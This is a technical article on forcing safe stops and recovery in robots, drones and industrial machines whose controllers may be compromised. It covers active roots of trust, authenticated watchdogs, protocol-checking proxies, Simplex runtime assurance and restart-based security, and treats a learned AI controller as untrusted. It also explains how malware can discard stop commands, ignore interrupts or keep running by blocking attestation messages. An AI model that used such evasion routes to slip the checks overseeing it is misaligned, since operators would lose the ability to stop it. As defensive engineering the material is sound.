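| One anomaly alarm, recent attestation valid | Slow down, check again, compare with an independent sensor |
| No attestation result, behaviour normal | Continue at reduced speed for a fixed time, then go to a safe place |
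| Unknown hash that matches a signed but unregistered update | Finish the current movement, stop in a safe place, have a person confirm the update |
| Unknown hash without an explanation | Start a fallback that does not depend on the suspect software |
| Dangerous movement, whatever attestation shows | Use the quickest fallback that is safe for this machine |

The last row does not depend on attestation, because a person in the path of a robot arm is in danger whether the cause is an attack or a broken sensor. The fourth row can be the hardest to carry out, because the gentlest fallbacks often rely on the suspect computer, where malware can ignore a command to slow down. Some designs therefore use an active root of trust, which can force a stop or block commands even when the other software is compromised.

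Waiting for better evidence leaves the attacker in control if the compromise is real, and malware may delete itself before a second measurement. The machine also travels farther before it stops. Reducing speed at the first alarm limits both the harm the attacker can do and the added distance.

Each grade also needs a time limit, because otherwise an attacker could block the attestation messages and leave a compromised robot working at reduced speed indefinitely. If the limit is very short, though, the attacker could stop the whole fleet by jamming the network. The right limit depends on what the machine could do in the meantime. A slow cart in an empty warehouse might run for an hour without a valid attestation, but a robot arm next to a person might run for only a few seconds.

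## How can a stop be guaranteed when the controller may be compromised?

An operator usually stops a machine remotely by sending its controller a command, but malware on the controller can discard that command. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) explains that an ordinary root of trust does not solve this problem because it is passive. It can prove to a verifier that the software has changed, but an order to reset, erase or update the device still has to pass through software that the malware controls. Somebody then has to visit each device and reprogram it by hand.

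In May 2026, the Danish robot-arm manufacturer Universal Robots disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-8153, that lets an attacker who can reach a particular network port run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. It affects versions of the company's PolyScope 5 software before 5.25.1, and the advisory rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. In an assessment of 8 May, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) reproduces, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. The flaw is in conventional software, but an AI model that moves such an arm sends its commands through the same kind of controller. After a break-in, a stop command that the operating system has to pass on cannot be guaranteed to work.

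The remedies either stop the machine without relying on the suspect computer or force that computer to run trusted code. How well each works depends largely on what the machine physically does while a chip resets or waits for an answer.

### Hardwired stops and safe torque off

The simplest remedy is a stop circuit that bypasses the controller and uses no software, so malware cannot delay the stop. In a typical emergency-stop circuit, a small current flows through the button and holds closed two contactors wired in series in the motors' power supply. If someone presses the button or a wire breaks, the current stops, both contactors spring open, and the motors lose power. If one contactor has welded shut, the other still cuts the power, and a feedback contact prevents the next start until the faulty contactor is replaced.

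Many motor drives have a function called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals in hardware, usually through two independent channels, so the drive cannot keep the motor turning, whatever speed the controller commands. The drive stays live, which allows a quick restart, but technicians must disconnect it before they touch the wiring.

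Either method used alone produces a category 0 stop. For a category 1 stop, a timer delays the power cut while the drive brakes. A compromised controller may misuse this delay, even to accelerate the machine, so the delay should be only slightly longer than the braking time.

A failed attestation has to stop the machine without anyone pressing a button, so the verifier needs its own contact in the stop circuit. This could be a relay that a small separate receiver holds closed only while valid messages arrive. The stop must also be independent of the AI controller's software. In many factories, programmable safety controllers have replaced much of the wiring. These controllers run software and are often networked, so attackers can target them too, as they did in the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant.

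A hardwired stop can act without waiting for a response, but it offers few actions. Cutting the power suits a fixed arm or a wheeled robot, but not a drone in flight, a standing humanoid or a reactor that needs cooling. For some of these machines, the circuit can also trigger a protective action. The contact that closes a reactor's feed valve can also open its cooling valve, and a contact on a drone can release a parachute.

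### Authenticated watchdog timers

A watchdog timer resets a computer unless the software restarts the timer at regular intervals. It catches crashes but not malware, which can also restart the timer. An authenticated watchdog timer can be restarted only with signed permission from a trusted server. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a version for small devices whose chips have a protected area that other software cannot alter.

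1. The protected area generates a random number and gives it to the ordinary software.
2. The ordinary software sends the number to the server and asks for more time.
3. If the server agrees, for instance because a recent attestation was valid, it signs a ticket containing the number.
4. The protected area checks the signature and the number, and postpones the reset.

The random number makes old tickets useless. Malware can still block the messages, but the device resets if no ticket arrives. Aliaj and colleagues note that, in this design, trusted code runs first after the reset.

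The time limit can be longer than the hardware timer's maximum. *The Lazarus Effect* gives an example in which the timer can count only up to one minute, so the protected area lets it run ten times for a limit of ten minutes. If malware takes over just after the device has received a ticket, it can keep control for nearly ten minutes. A robot moving at 2 m/s could travel nearly 1.2 km in that time, so the timer limits how long a compromise lasts but cannot replace an emergency stop.

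Shortly before the reset, an interrupt gives the software a chance to bring the machine to rest. Compromised software can ignore the interrupt, so the machine has to be able to survive a reset in the middle of a movement. On many microcontrollers, a reset disconnects the output pins, and a resistor on the circuit board then determines whether the motor electronics receive an "on" or "off" signal. If the designer chose the resistor with only normal operation in mind, a reset might switch a motor on.

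The table shows roughly what happens if the motor commands drop to zero, any spring-applied brakes close, and no other computer takes over.

| Machine | After one second | After ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Brakes hold it in place | Brakes still hold it |
| Warehouse robot at 2 m/s | At rest about 1 m further on | Still at rest, perhaps blocking an aisle |
| Car at 20 m/s | Almost 20 m further on, without steering | At rest in an unplanned place, or has crashed |
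| Multirotor drone | Has fallen almost 5 m and may be tumbling | On the ground |
| Humanoid | Is falling or has fallen | On the floor |
| Heat-producing reaction | Has hardly changed | May be overheating if cooling depended on the controller |

A drone cannot go even a second without control. A reactor probably can, but it may not survive ten minutes. A small microcontroller restarts in a fraction of a second, but a computer that has to load a large AI model into memory may take a minute or more, which is too long for most moving machines. These machines usually have separate, smaller motor controllers, which should bring the machine to a controlled stop when the large computer stops sending commands.

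### Forcing trusted code to run

The watchdog acts only when its timer expires, but GAROTA, a design by Aliaj and colleagues, can respond to any event that can interrupt the processor, such as a sensor signal, a timer or a network message. This active root of trust is a small hardware monitor beside the processor of a simple microcontroller, and it gives two guarantees.

Guaranteed triggering means that the chosen event always starts the trusted code. A monitor tracks which instruction the processor is running and which memory it is writing to. If untrusted software tries to alter the program memory, change the trigger's settings or switch off interrupts, the monitor resets the chip before the change takes effect.

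The second guarantee is re-triggering on failure. Once the trusted code starts, it must run to the end without interruption. If anything interferes, the chip resets and runs the trusted code again before any other application. The reset also switches off interrupts and direct memory access (which lets other hardware write to memory without the processor), so malware cannot use them to disturb the second attempt.

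Aliaj and colleagues state the guarantees in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The first is

G (trigger → F (PC = s)),

where PC is the address of the current instruction and *s* is the first instruction of the trusted code. G means "at all times" and F means "at some later time". In words, whenever the trigger occurs, the processor eventually reaches the start of the trusted code.

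To prove this, they broke the guarantees down into simpler rules for the monitor, such as "any untrusted write to program memory causes a reset". A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, confirmed that the hardware follows the rules. A second tool proved that the rules together imply both guarantees, given a model of how the processor behaves. Checking the hardware took 3.1 seconds on a desktop computer.

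The proof has three limitations that matter for a machine. It does not cover the trusted code itself, so a faulty stop routine would still be guaranteed to run. It assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. It also guarantees only that the code will run "eventually", without a deadline. A processor normally responds to an interrupt within microseconds, but an engineer calculating a stopping distance must measure or prove the delay separately.

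Aliaj and colleagues built three examples. In the first, a temperature sensor triggers an alarm even if malware controls the rest of the software. In the second, a timer starts a safety task at fixed intervals. In the third, trusted code inspects every incoming network message and resets the chip if it finds a reset command, so malware cannot discard the command first.

The monitor requires little extra hardware. It added 42 look-up tables (small blocks of logic), a 2.3% increase, and 33 registers, a 4.8% increase, to the openMSP430, an open-source version of a common low-power microcontroller. It reserves 2 KB of program memory for trusted code and did not measurably slow other software. These results apply to chips with a few kilobytes of memory. The tests did not include a computer that can run a large AI model, though a chip of this size could control the relay that stops the machine.

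No other code can run while the trusted code is running. In the alarm example, the processor counts to 100 million while the buzzer sounds, which takes at least six seconds even on a 16 MHz chip. This delay is harmless if the chip only monitors temperature. If it also controlled a motor, the trusted code would have to put the motor into a safe state before doing anything else.

The order of actions also matters because malware can deliberately trigger resets. Aliaj and colleagues argue that GAROTA gives malware no new power to do this, since any program on such a simple chip can reset it anyway. That is right for the chip, but a machine whose controller restarts every few milliseconds still needs motors, brakes and valves that remain safe throughout.

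### Sending the evidence before the repair

A reset can remove malware from working memory, but it does not fix the weakness that let the malware in. To find that weakness, technicians need a log of the program's execution path, which a compromised device may not send. *ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) combines control-flow attestation with an active root of trust so that the log reaches the verifier, provided the network works at some point.

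In ACFA, hardware records every jump the program makes in a log that no software can change. Trusted code takes over when the log is full, a timer expires, the device starts up or the program finishes. It signs the log, sends it to the verifier and keeps resending it until an authenticated reply arrives. If the verifier approves the log, the program continues where it left off. If not, the trusted code starts a repair, which may mean installing new software, erasing memory or shutting the device down.

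The program is paused during the whole exchange. One round took 656 ms for a 1 KB program and 768 ms for an 8 KB one, mostly to measure the memory and communicate. The drone autopilot ArduPilot would miss about 260 to 310 cycles of its main loop in that time. ACFA suits devices that wait for a request, take a reading and report it, which is the use Caulfield and colleagues have in mind. It adds almost a fifth to the original processor's hardware, far more than GAROTA does.

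A machine can keep moving while its control program is paused. On many microcontrollers, a separate timer circuit generates the pulses that drive a motor, and it continues with its last settings while the processor is busy. One of the test programs for ACFA controls a syringe pump. With the smaller of two log sizes, the log filled up seven times in a single run, and the program paused each time. Whether a real pump would stop or keep injecting during these pauses depends on its motor electronics. The trusted code can ensure that the pump stops by switching the motor off before it sends the log.

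ACFA requires a new chip. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto et al., 2024) achieves similar guarantees on an existing one, an ARM Cortex-M33 with TrustZone-M, which divides the chip into a secure and a non-secure part. The secure part contains the trusted code, stores the log and controls the timer. Since the chip has no hardware for recording jumps, the application has to call the secure part at each jump with more than one possible destination. These calls alone increased the running time of a simple ultrasonic sensor program from 0.2 to 0.4 ms and that of a search program from 0.6 to 13.4 ms. Including the exchange of messages, TRACES added about 12.5 to 268 ms per run.

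The TRACES prototype offers three repairs: freezing the device, disabling the compromised application, or erasing that application. All three leave the machine without its normal controller. A fixed arm can wait with its brakes engaged until somebody installs new software, but a humanoid has to be sitting or lying down before its balancing program is erased.

If the verifier does not reply, both designs keep the application paused by default, which the ACFA paper calls the strict policy. The paper also describes a best-effort policy, under which the program resumes after a time limit, but sees little reason to guarantee availability to a compromised application. This argument assumes that the application is compromised, which nobody knows while the network is down. The paper suggests using the strict policy in a nuclear facility. That may be right for a sensor whose false readings could mislead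 the staff, but not for the controller of a cooling pump, because the pump has to keep running whether or not a verifier replies.

In the later paper, Caulfield and colleagues acknowledge that waiting harms systems with real-time tasks. They propose an alternative in which TRACES lets the application run until the next report is due and then sends the old and new logs together. With the prototype's five-second timer, this would let malware act for up to about ten seconds instead of five.

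### Replacing commands that break the protocol

The remedies so far take effect after something has gone wrong inside the controller. A checker between the controller and the motors can instead block individual commands. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (Amorim, Kann and colleagues, 2024) presents such a checker against attacks in which every command looks harmless but the sequence is dangerous. The paper cites a 2014 attack that damaged a steel mill's blast furnace by violating its shutdown procedure.

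Their own example is a model warehouse with nine bays, each holding one red, white or blue item. A crane puts items in and takes them out. If all the bays are full, the controller should refuse to store another item. A compromised controller can order the crane to store it anyway, and the crane then pushes the item into an occupied bay.

To prevent this, engineers first describe every command in F*, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. For each command, they define when it is valid and how it changes the state of the warehouse. For example, "Store a red item" is valid if at least one bay is empty, and it changes one empty bay to red. An invalid command leads to a special state called Wrong.

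The engineers then write a protocol, a set of rules that determines which commands may follow in which situation. They prove that no valid starting state σ can lead to Wrong as long as the system follows the protocol:

for all σ: ⟨protocol, σ⟩ does not lead to Wrong.

The proof does not cover a compromised controller, which might not follow the protocol. Amorim and colleagues therefore add dynamic protocol attestation. All commands must pass through a proxy program, which tracks the state and checks the sequence of commands against the protocol. The proxy forwards commands that conform, and the system executes a fail-safe command in place of any that do not.

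This approach reduces the amount of software engineers have to verify. They need to trust the operating system, the message software, the proxy, and the drivers that move the hardware, but not the controller, so it makes no difference whether an attacker, a programming error, or an AI model produced a bad command. A language model that directs a warehouse robot could send its commands through such a proxy, although Amorim and colleagues did not test this.

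They measured the delay in a software simulation of the warehouse, running it for 30 seconds with the check and 30 seconds without. The average time per command rose about 31%, from 0.145 to 0.190 ms. The slowest 1% of commands also took about 30% longer, so the check did not cause unusually long delays. They reported a throughput loss of about 32%, but their message counts, 191,250 without the check and 145,054 with it, show a loss of about 24%.

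An extra 0.045 ms hardly matters for a warehouse crane. Even a car at 20 m/s moves less than a millimetre in that time. However, the simulated client in this test sent only requests that conformed to the protocol, so the figures cover only the time added by checking conforming commands. They do not cover how long the system takes to replace a non-conforming command or how the machine then behaves. Amorim and colleagues report that the proxy found non-conforming commands, but give no detection rate. They also wrote the proxy by hand, so a programming error in it could undermine the proof.

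Guaranteeing a safe stop depends on having a fail-safe command that is safe in every state. In a section titled "Fail-Safes Are Not Always Safe", Amorim and colleagues note that some systems may have no such command, and that the fail-safe may rely on the device an attacker has compromised. They suggest alerting a human operator as a backup, which helps only if the process can wait for the operator.

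Their method also assumes that doing nothing is always safe. They give the counterexample of a controller that switches another component on and off at exact intervals, where blocking one command may leave the component on too long. The proxy may also block commands that were preventing damage elsewhere. Since the protocol does not guarantee timing, they recommend leaving such tasks to the drivers. The method therefore suits commands like "store the item" better than the hundreds of small corrections per second that keep a drone level. It also requires states that can be listed one by one, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously.

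### Stops as a means of denial of service

Any mechanism that can force a stop could also be used to disable the machine. An attacker who has compromised the controller gains little from this, because they can already stop the machine. The new danger comes from people who have no access to the machine but can interrupt its network.

Suppose 1,000 robots have a watchdog limit of 60 seconds and renew their permission every 10 seconds. When the server fails, each robot has between 50 and 60 seconds left. A 45-second outage stops none of them, a 55-second outage stops about half, and an outage of more than a minute stops all 1,000 within ten seconds of each other. Staff can deal with a few robots stopping at different times, but a thousand stopping together may block every aisle. A fleet of cars could block a city's streets, including the routes that repair crews need. The timer runs out in the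 same way whether the server has crashed, somebody has cut a cable or an attacker is jamming the radio link.

Cryptography cannot prevent an attacker from blocking messages. Such an attacker can keep a machine running if it needs a signed order to stop, or halt it if it needs signed permission to continue. The designer has to decide which failure is less harmful for each machine. A warehouse robot should usually stop when it receives no messages, whereas a cooling pump should keep running. GAROTA and the strict version of ACFA do not resolve this dilemma, because GAROTA excludes jamming from the attacks it considers and the strict version of ACFA halts the device if messages never get through.

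One option is to put the verifier on the same site as the machines, or on a separate chip inside each machine. The machines can then keep running when the internet connection fails, and a broken verifier affects at most one site. But the operator has to protect, update and supply keys to many verifiers instead of one. Some will be in places where an attacker could open the case, and an attacker who takes over a verifier can keep approving compromised machines.

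Having several verifiers vote reduces both risks. If each verifier is out of service 1% of the time, a machine that depends on one has no verifier for about 88 hours a year. If approval from any two of three is enough and their failures are independent, this falls to about 2.6 hours. An attacker would have to take over two verifiers to keep a compromised machine running, and disable two to stop a healthy one. But a power cut that affects all three would still stop the whole site.

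Another response is to allow a grace period in which the machine may continue without permission, preferably at reduced speed. In the earlier example of a fleet of 1,000 robots, suppose the network fails for more than one minute 50 times a year, and for more than ten minutes 4 times a year. If each stop costs 20 euros per robot, a one-minute limit costs 1,000 × 50 × 20 = 1 million euros a year, and a ten-minute limit costs 80,000 euros. The longer limit saves 920,000 euros a year. If ten robots a year are compromised, the longer limit is worthwhile only if the attacker's additional nine minutes cause less than 92,000 euros of harm per robot on average.

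If the outage continues, a grace period only postpones a fleet-wide stop. Giving each robot a slightly different grace period spreads out the stops, so staff can clear the aisles as robots stop. But the robots with the longest grace periods also run longest without supervision.

Authentication helps against a different attack, in which someone forges a stop command. The network example in GAROTA resets the chip on an unsigned command, and Aliaj and colleagues stress that a real system should authenticate it. On the microcontroller used for ACFA, checking one message from the verifier took about 96 ms, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 19 cm. The chip can check only about ten messages a second, so the designer has to prevent a flood of forged messages from tying it up.

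Authentication can also reject a genuine stop command, for instance if a key has expired or the sender has the wrong one. People near the machine therefore need a hardwired stop button that works without a key or password. Only people on site can misuse such a button, and they can usually stop only one machine at a time.

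## Can the machine regain control by itself?

A drone in flight has to stay under control even if an attacker has taken over its main controller. In experiments, some machines have regained control without human help by switching to a simpler controller, restarting their software, disabling the feature under attack, or replacing false sensor readings with calculated ones. Each method works against only some kinds of attack, and none repairs the flaw that let the attacker in.

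### The Simplex architecture

Many of these methods build on the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A high-performance controller does the machine's normal work but is unverified, usually because it is too complex. A backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe. A switch, which also needs verification, monitors the machine's physical state. It transfers control to the backup before the high-performance controller can bring the machine into a state where the backup could not keep it safe.

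The backup controller usually cannot do the machine's job. Abdi, Chen and colleagues point out in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (2019) that it keeps the machine safe but does not move it towards its goal, so a useful machine needs both controllers. The switch therefore has to return control to the main controller at some point. If it did so as soon as the machine was back within the limit, the two controllers could alternate many times a second, so designers usually require the machine to be inside the limit by some extra margin first.

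A Simplex switch only compares the machine's state with a limit, so it does not have to determine whether the main controller has been hacked, contains a programming error or has misread a scene. This avoids the main weakness of anomaly alarms, which is that they have to infer that something is wrong. A cautious limit will still cause some needless interventions.

### The recoverable set

The limit comes from the recoverable set. Let *x* be the state of the machine, a list of numbers such as its position and speed, and let *S* contain all the states that break no safety rule at that moment. The recoverable set is then

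R = {x in S : if the backup takes over at x, every later state is also in S}.

A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s is still in *S*, because it has not hit anything, but it is not in *R*.

Engineers can rarely calculate *R* exactly. A drone's state has about twelve numbers, so checking 100 values of each would mean 10²⁴ combinations. Engineers instead look for a smaller set that they can prove lies inside *R*. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a common way to find one.

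1. Engineers approximate the machine's motion by a linear equation, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where *u* stands for the commands to the motors.
2. They write the safety rules as linear inequalities, Hx ≤ h.
3. An optimisation program finds two matrices, *K* and *P*. The first defines the backup controller, u = Kx. The second defines the quantity V(x) = xᵀPx, which behaves like stored energy that the backup always reduces.
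4. The program chooses *P* so that every state with V(x) < 1 obeys the rules. Since *V* can only fall while the backup is in control, a machine that starts in this region stays in it.

For example, suppose a room must stay between 20 and 30 °C. If *x* is the difference from 25 °C, *V* = *x*²/25 is below 1 exactly when the temperature is between those limits. A backup that always heats a cool room and cools a warm one makes *V* fall, so the temperature never leaves the limits.

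Abdi and colleagues say engineers have used this method for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16 fighter. They add that engineers generally cannot construct such a backup for nonlinear systems, except for certain classes. A walking humanoid is a hard case because its feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground.

### A vehicle driving towards a wall

For a vehicle moving in a straight line, *R* is easy to calculate. Suppose the vehicle drives towards a wall at *v* = 10 m/s, its main controller could accelerate it at *a* = 2 m/s², and the backup brakes at *b* = 5 m/s². The backup can stop the vehicle if the wall is at least v²/(2b) = 10 m away.

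The switch has to act earlier than that because it checks the state only at intervals. If it decides every τ = 0.1 s, the main controller could accelerate until the next decision. The switch must therefore act when the distance is down to

d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) = 1.00 + 0.01 + 10.40 ≈ 11.4 m.

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance from the new speed of 10.2 m/s. A switch that checked only once a second would have to act at 25.4 m, so checking less often makes much more of the space in front of the wall unusable.

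### Protecting people from a learned controller

Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance when they apply it to a controller they cannot verify in advance. It suits AI because nobody can prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation. In the example, the network may drive the vehicle in any way beyond 11.4 m, and the engineers only have to verify the brakes, the backup and the switch.

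The guarantee covers only dangers that engineers have expressed as limits on the state, and some harmful actions, such as putting a plastic bowl on a hot hob, are hard to express that way. The switch also needs the distance to the wall. If it takes that distance from the same neural network that steers the vehicle, an obstacle that the network fails to detect will be missing from the switch's calculation too. The switch therefore needs a separate sensor, such as a simple laser scanner.

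When designers can't calculate a machine's recoverable set, they can estimate it. Sun and colleagues built a stoppability monitor for humanoids that does this with a neural network, so it has the structure of runtime assurance but lacks the proof.

### Restarting before the attacker can do damage

A Simplex design fails if malware reaches the switch. Abdi and colleagues note that the usual versions assume only part of the software misbehaves, which may be true of a programming error but not of an attacker with full access. One remedy is to put the switch and the backup on a separate computer. Another, restart-based protection, needs only one computer and a timer. It relies on the machine's inertia, since even an attacker with full control needs time to push the machine from a safe state into an unsafe one.

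The computer goes through the following cycle.

1. It restarts and loads its software from memory that nobody can alter remotely.
2. A secure interval begins, during which the network and debugging ports stay closed. The backup controls the machine while another program calculates how long the machine could withstand an attacker.
3. The program sends the result to a protected timer, a separate chip that accepts only one setting after each restart.
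4. The computer opens its ports and starts the main controller, which the method treats as hostile from this moment on.
5. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer, whatever the software is doing.

An authenticated watchdog timer also forces restarts, but it depends on permission from a server. Here the restart deadline follows from the machine's physics, so a network failure does not affect it.

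In the vehicle example, the untrusted period *T* has to include the reboot, because the motors keep following the last command they received. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates for the whole period and the backup then brakes. From 100 m away, this requires

10T + T² + (10 + 2T)²/10 ≤ 100,

which gives a *T* of at most about 4.4 s. By then the vehicle would be moving at 18.9 m/s with 35.7 m to go, exactly its braking distance. If the reboot takes 2 s, the main controller may run for 2.4 s.

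At 10 m/s, *T* is shorter than the 2 s reboot once the vehicle is less than 43.6 m from the wall. The backup then stays in control and brakes until *T* is long enough for a reboot. The main controller may take over even a stationary vehicle only if it is more than 5.6 m from the wall, so under this scheme it could never park the vehicle close to the wall. With a switch that malware could not reach, the main controller could drive at 10 m/s until the vehicle was 11.4 m from the wall.

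For a general machine, Abdi and colleagues prove that a restart time is safe if it meets three conditions:

- The attacker cannot bring the machine into an unsafe state before the reboot is complete.
- From every state the machine could be in by then, the backup keeps it safe for a further fixed period.
- By the end of that period, the backup has brought the machine into the region where it can hold it safe indefinitely.

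The attacker's commands are unknown, so the program calculates all the states the machine could reach under any command its motors can carry out. It deliberately overestimates this set, which shortens the permitted time but ensures that it is never too long if the model of the machine is right.

### A helicopter and a warehouse

Abdi and colleagues tested the method on two very different systems. The first was a laboratory helicopter with two fans, mounted on a stand so that it can tilt, rise and turn. It is safe as long as the fans do not hit the surface below. In the most favourable states, its computer could run for up to 1.23 s before a restart, and a reboot took 0.39 s.

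The second was a simulated warehouse room that had to stay between 20 and 30 °C, with heating and cooling in both the room and the floor. In the best case, the permitted time was 6,235 s (about 1 hour and 44 minutes). This time depends on both the air temperature and the heat stored in the floor, so a room still within its limits may have little time left.

With common states weighted more heavily, the main controller was available 64.3% of the time on the helicopter and 99.9% in the warehouse. A different averaging method in the 2019 paper gave 51.2% for the helicopter. Frequent restarts therefore take up little of a slow process's time, but between a third and a half of the time of a fast, unstable machine.

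The team also attacked both systems. On the real helicopter, the simulated malware shut down the main controller, fed it false sensor values within the software or switched off the fans immediately after each secure interval. The helicopter never hit the surface. But in the attack on the fans, it spent most of its time restarting or recovering and made no progress along its path. In the warehouse, malware ran both heaters at full power while it was 45 °C outside, and the system restarted before the room reached 30 °C.

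The attacker could therefore stop the machine from working, but could not damage it. The main controllers in these tests were conventional ones without AI, but this matters less than in most experiments of this kind because the method assumes that the main controller does the worst thing possible. The reboot time could be a bigger problem. A computer that has to load a large AI model should start the backup before loading the model, so that the machine is without control only for the short first part of the boot.

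### When restarts at fixed intervals make things worse

Some operators might prefer to restart a machine at regular intervals without calculating a safe time. Abdi and colleagues show that this helps only if attacks need time to develop. Suppose that an attack succeeds with a probability of 10% in the first 20 s after a start, and that an attacker who fails in that time has no further chance for several minutes. Without restarts, the probability of damage after 200 s is 10%. If the machine restarts every 20 s and the attempts are independent, the attacker gets ten chances, and the probability rises to

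1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

But if the attack always needs at least a minute, restarting every 20 s prevents it completely. The operator needs to know roughly how quickly attacks succeed, which nobody knows for a new kind of attack.

### A protected backup on the same chip

In their later paper, Abdi and colleagues avoid most of the restarts by using ARM's TrustZone to put the backup and the calculation of the safe period in a protected part of the chip. At the end of each safe period, the chip pauses the ordinary software and runs the protected part, which checks the state and steers the machine back if necessary.

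Switching takes less than 12 microseconds, compared with 390 ms for a reboot. The helicopter's main controller could work in a range of states more than three times as large, and its availability rose from 51.2% to 85.1%. It did not reach 100% because the protected part still needs time for its calculations. The warehouse showed no noticeable improvement. A chip with a protected part costs more than the simplest microcontrollers.

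Without restarts, malware can remain in the ordinary software indefinitely. It cannot make the machine unsafe, but it can keep the machine from doing its job. The prototype therefore has a 0.1% chance of restarting at each check. If the checks were a second apart, malware would remain for about 17 minutes on average. The protected part delays each of these restarts until the machine is far enough from danger to stay safe during the reboot.

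### Removing the feature that the attacker used

A restart clears malware from working memory, but the computer then loads the same flawed program, and an attacker can use the flaw again as soon as the ports open. The read-only memory stops malware from surviving a restart, but it also prevents the operator from correcting the flaw remotely. Abdi and colleagues vary the order in which tasks start and run after each restart, which delays a repeat attack by making it harder but doesn't remove the flaw.

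Li, Wang and Zhang's *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* presents Gecko, a system that disables the exploited feature instead. Gecko is also meant to avoid the delay of a restart. On the Jackal, a small wheeled robot, a full reboot took 87.3 s and restarting the control program alone took 3.56 s, but the robot had to recover within about 0.2 s to stay within 0.4 m of its path.

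Gecko divides the control program into isolated compartments, normally one for each task, and records which compartments exchange data. When its detector reports an attack, Gecko uses this record to trace the attack back to the compartment that received the malicious input. Tracking every instruction would be more precise but would make the program 37 times slower, according to a figure that Li and colleagues cite. Gecko uses the coarse division in normal operation and divides a suspect compartment more finely only after an attack.

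A simpler replacement then takes over from the exploited compartment. If the input was not essential, as with a debugging display, the replacement returns the first value the original compartment produced. If the input came from a sensor the machine needs, developers have to write a better replacement in advance, such as a program that estimates the missing reading from the other sensors.

Gecko also has to undo the damage in memory. It may detect an attack long after the attack began, so a recent backup could already contain the malware. Gecko therefore restores the single backup it made just after start-up, before any outside input arrived. To avoid recalibrating the sensors, which can take several seconds, it blocks unauthorised changes to their settings during operation.

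Li and colleagues tested Gecko on a simulated drone, on the Jackal's computer connected to a simulation, and on a real robot arm. It increased running time by an average of 8.28% on the drone and 7.52% on the Jackal. During recovery, tasks met 83.3% of their deadlines. That may be enough for the kind of machine Li and colleagues have in mind, which can tolerate an occasional late command, but missing one deadline in six would be far too many for a machine where every missed deadline is dangerous.

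Removing features could let an attacker who knows several flaws strip the machine of one function after another. If the exploited input is the network connection that carries the operator's stop command, removing it might also cut the operator off from a machine that has just been attacked. A separate stop circuit would still work. Gecko also needs the program's source code, and its tests cover only attacks that corrupt memory. An AI model can misread a scene without corrupting memory, and Gecko would then have nothing to disable.

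### When the sensors give false readings

All the methods so far assume that the sensor readings are correct. An attacker can also falsify these readings from outside without changing the software, for example with false satellite signals or with sound that disturbs a gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation. A restart does not help, because the clean software receives the same false readings.

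The usual remedy is a virtual sensor, a calculation of what the real sensor should be showing. It starts from the last trustworthy state and applies the commands sent since then:

x̂ₖ₊₁ = Ax̂ₖ + Buₖ,

where x̂ₖ is the estimated state at step *k*. Small errors accumulate because nothing corrects the estimate. If the model is wrong about a drone's acceleration by 0.1 m/s², perhaps because of wind, its estimated position is off by 5 m after 10 s and by 45 m after 30 s. A virtual sensor can therefore bridge a short attack or a landing, but not a long flight.

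Once a machine has an estimate of its state, it needs a recovery controller to bring it somewhere safe. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that receives false satellite signals, which make it overestimate its height. Without a defence, the drone descends until it lands. With the paper's method, a detector detects that the reported height does not fit the commands, and the recovery controller uses predicted heights to return the drone to a safe range.

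One version treats all the sensors as unreliable, while the other assumes that the drone has identified the false sensor and uses the rest. Both had higher success rates than two earlier methods as sensor noise increased, and the second version did slightly better than the first. Its advantage depends on the drone identifying the false sensor correctly.

In these designs, somebody has to enter the safe destination before the flight. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose that a language model with access to the camera should choose it. In their example, two of four buildings have people on them, and the model should pick one of the other two. They acknowledge that it might choose a place that is unsafe or out of reach, and plan a separate program to check each choice. They report no test results for this planner. It would also put an AI model in the fallback, which is supposed to be the simple,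 verified part of a Simplex design.

### Recovery that follows the mission's rules

Avoiding an immediate crash is not enough if the machine then flies into forbidden airspace. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) demonstrate this with a simulated drone that was circling at 30 m and used an earlier recovery method. When they falsified its satellite position, it did not crash at once but left its permitted area and crossed a geofence, a virtual boundary around a forbidden zone. When they attacked its gyroscope, it dropped to 15 m and kept flying at that height, although the mission required at least 25 m.

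SpecGuard is a recovery controller that learns to follow such rules. Its designers express twelve of them in temporal logic, for example

G (distance to obstacle > 5 m),

where G again means "at all times". The controller then practises in simulation and receives a reward that depends on how well it follows the rules. The reward has to be gradual. For the rule that the drone must stay within 10 m of its path, it is

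ρ = 1/(1 + e^(k(f − 10))),

where *f* is the current deviation in metres and *k* sets how steeply the reward falls. Beyond 10 m it is zero. With *k* = 1, a drone earns 0.99 at a deviation of 5 m but only 0.73 at 9 m, so it learns to correct its course before it breaks the rule. In attack-free simulations, controllers trained with a simple reward of one or zero still broke rules in about 25% of cases. Those trained with the gradual reward broke none in 500 missions.

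In a second phase of training, another learning program attacks the sensors and earns a reward whenever SpecGuard fails. The system keeps the false readings within manageable limits by rebuilding the state from a history recorded before the attack and from the sensors that still appear sound.

Dash and colleagues compared SpecGuard with five earlier methods on a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle. They added errors to six kinds of sensor, including satellite positioning, gyroscopes and barometers. They counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle completed its mission and ended within 5 m of its destination.

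| | SpecGuard | Five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery, large errors | 92.1% | 37.5–46% |
| Rules broken, large errors | 13.5% | 66.8–79.1% |
| Recovery, small or slowly growing errors | 90.4% | 17–43% |
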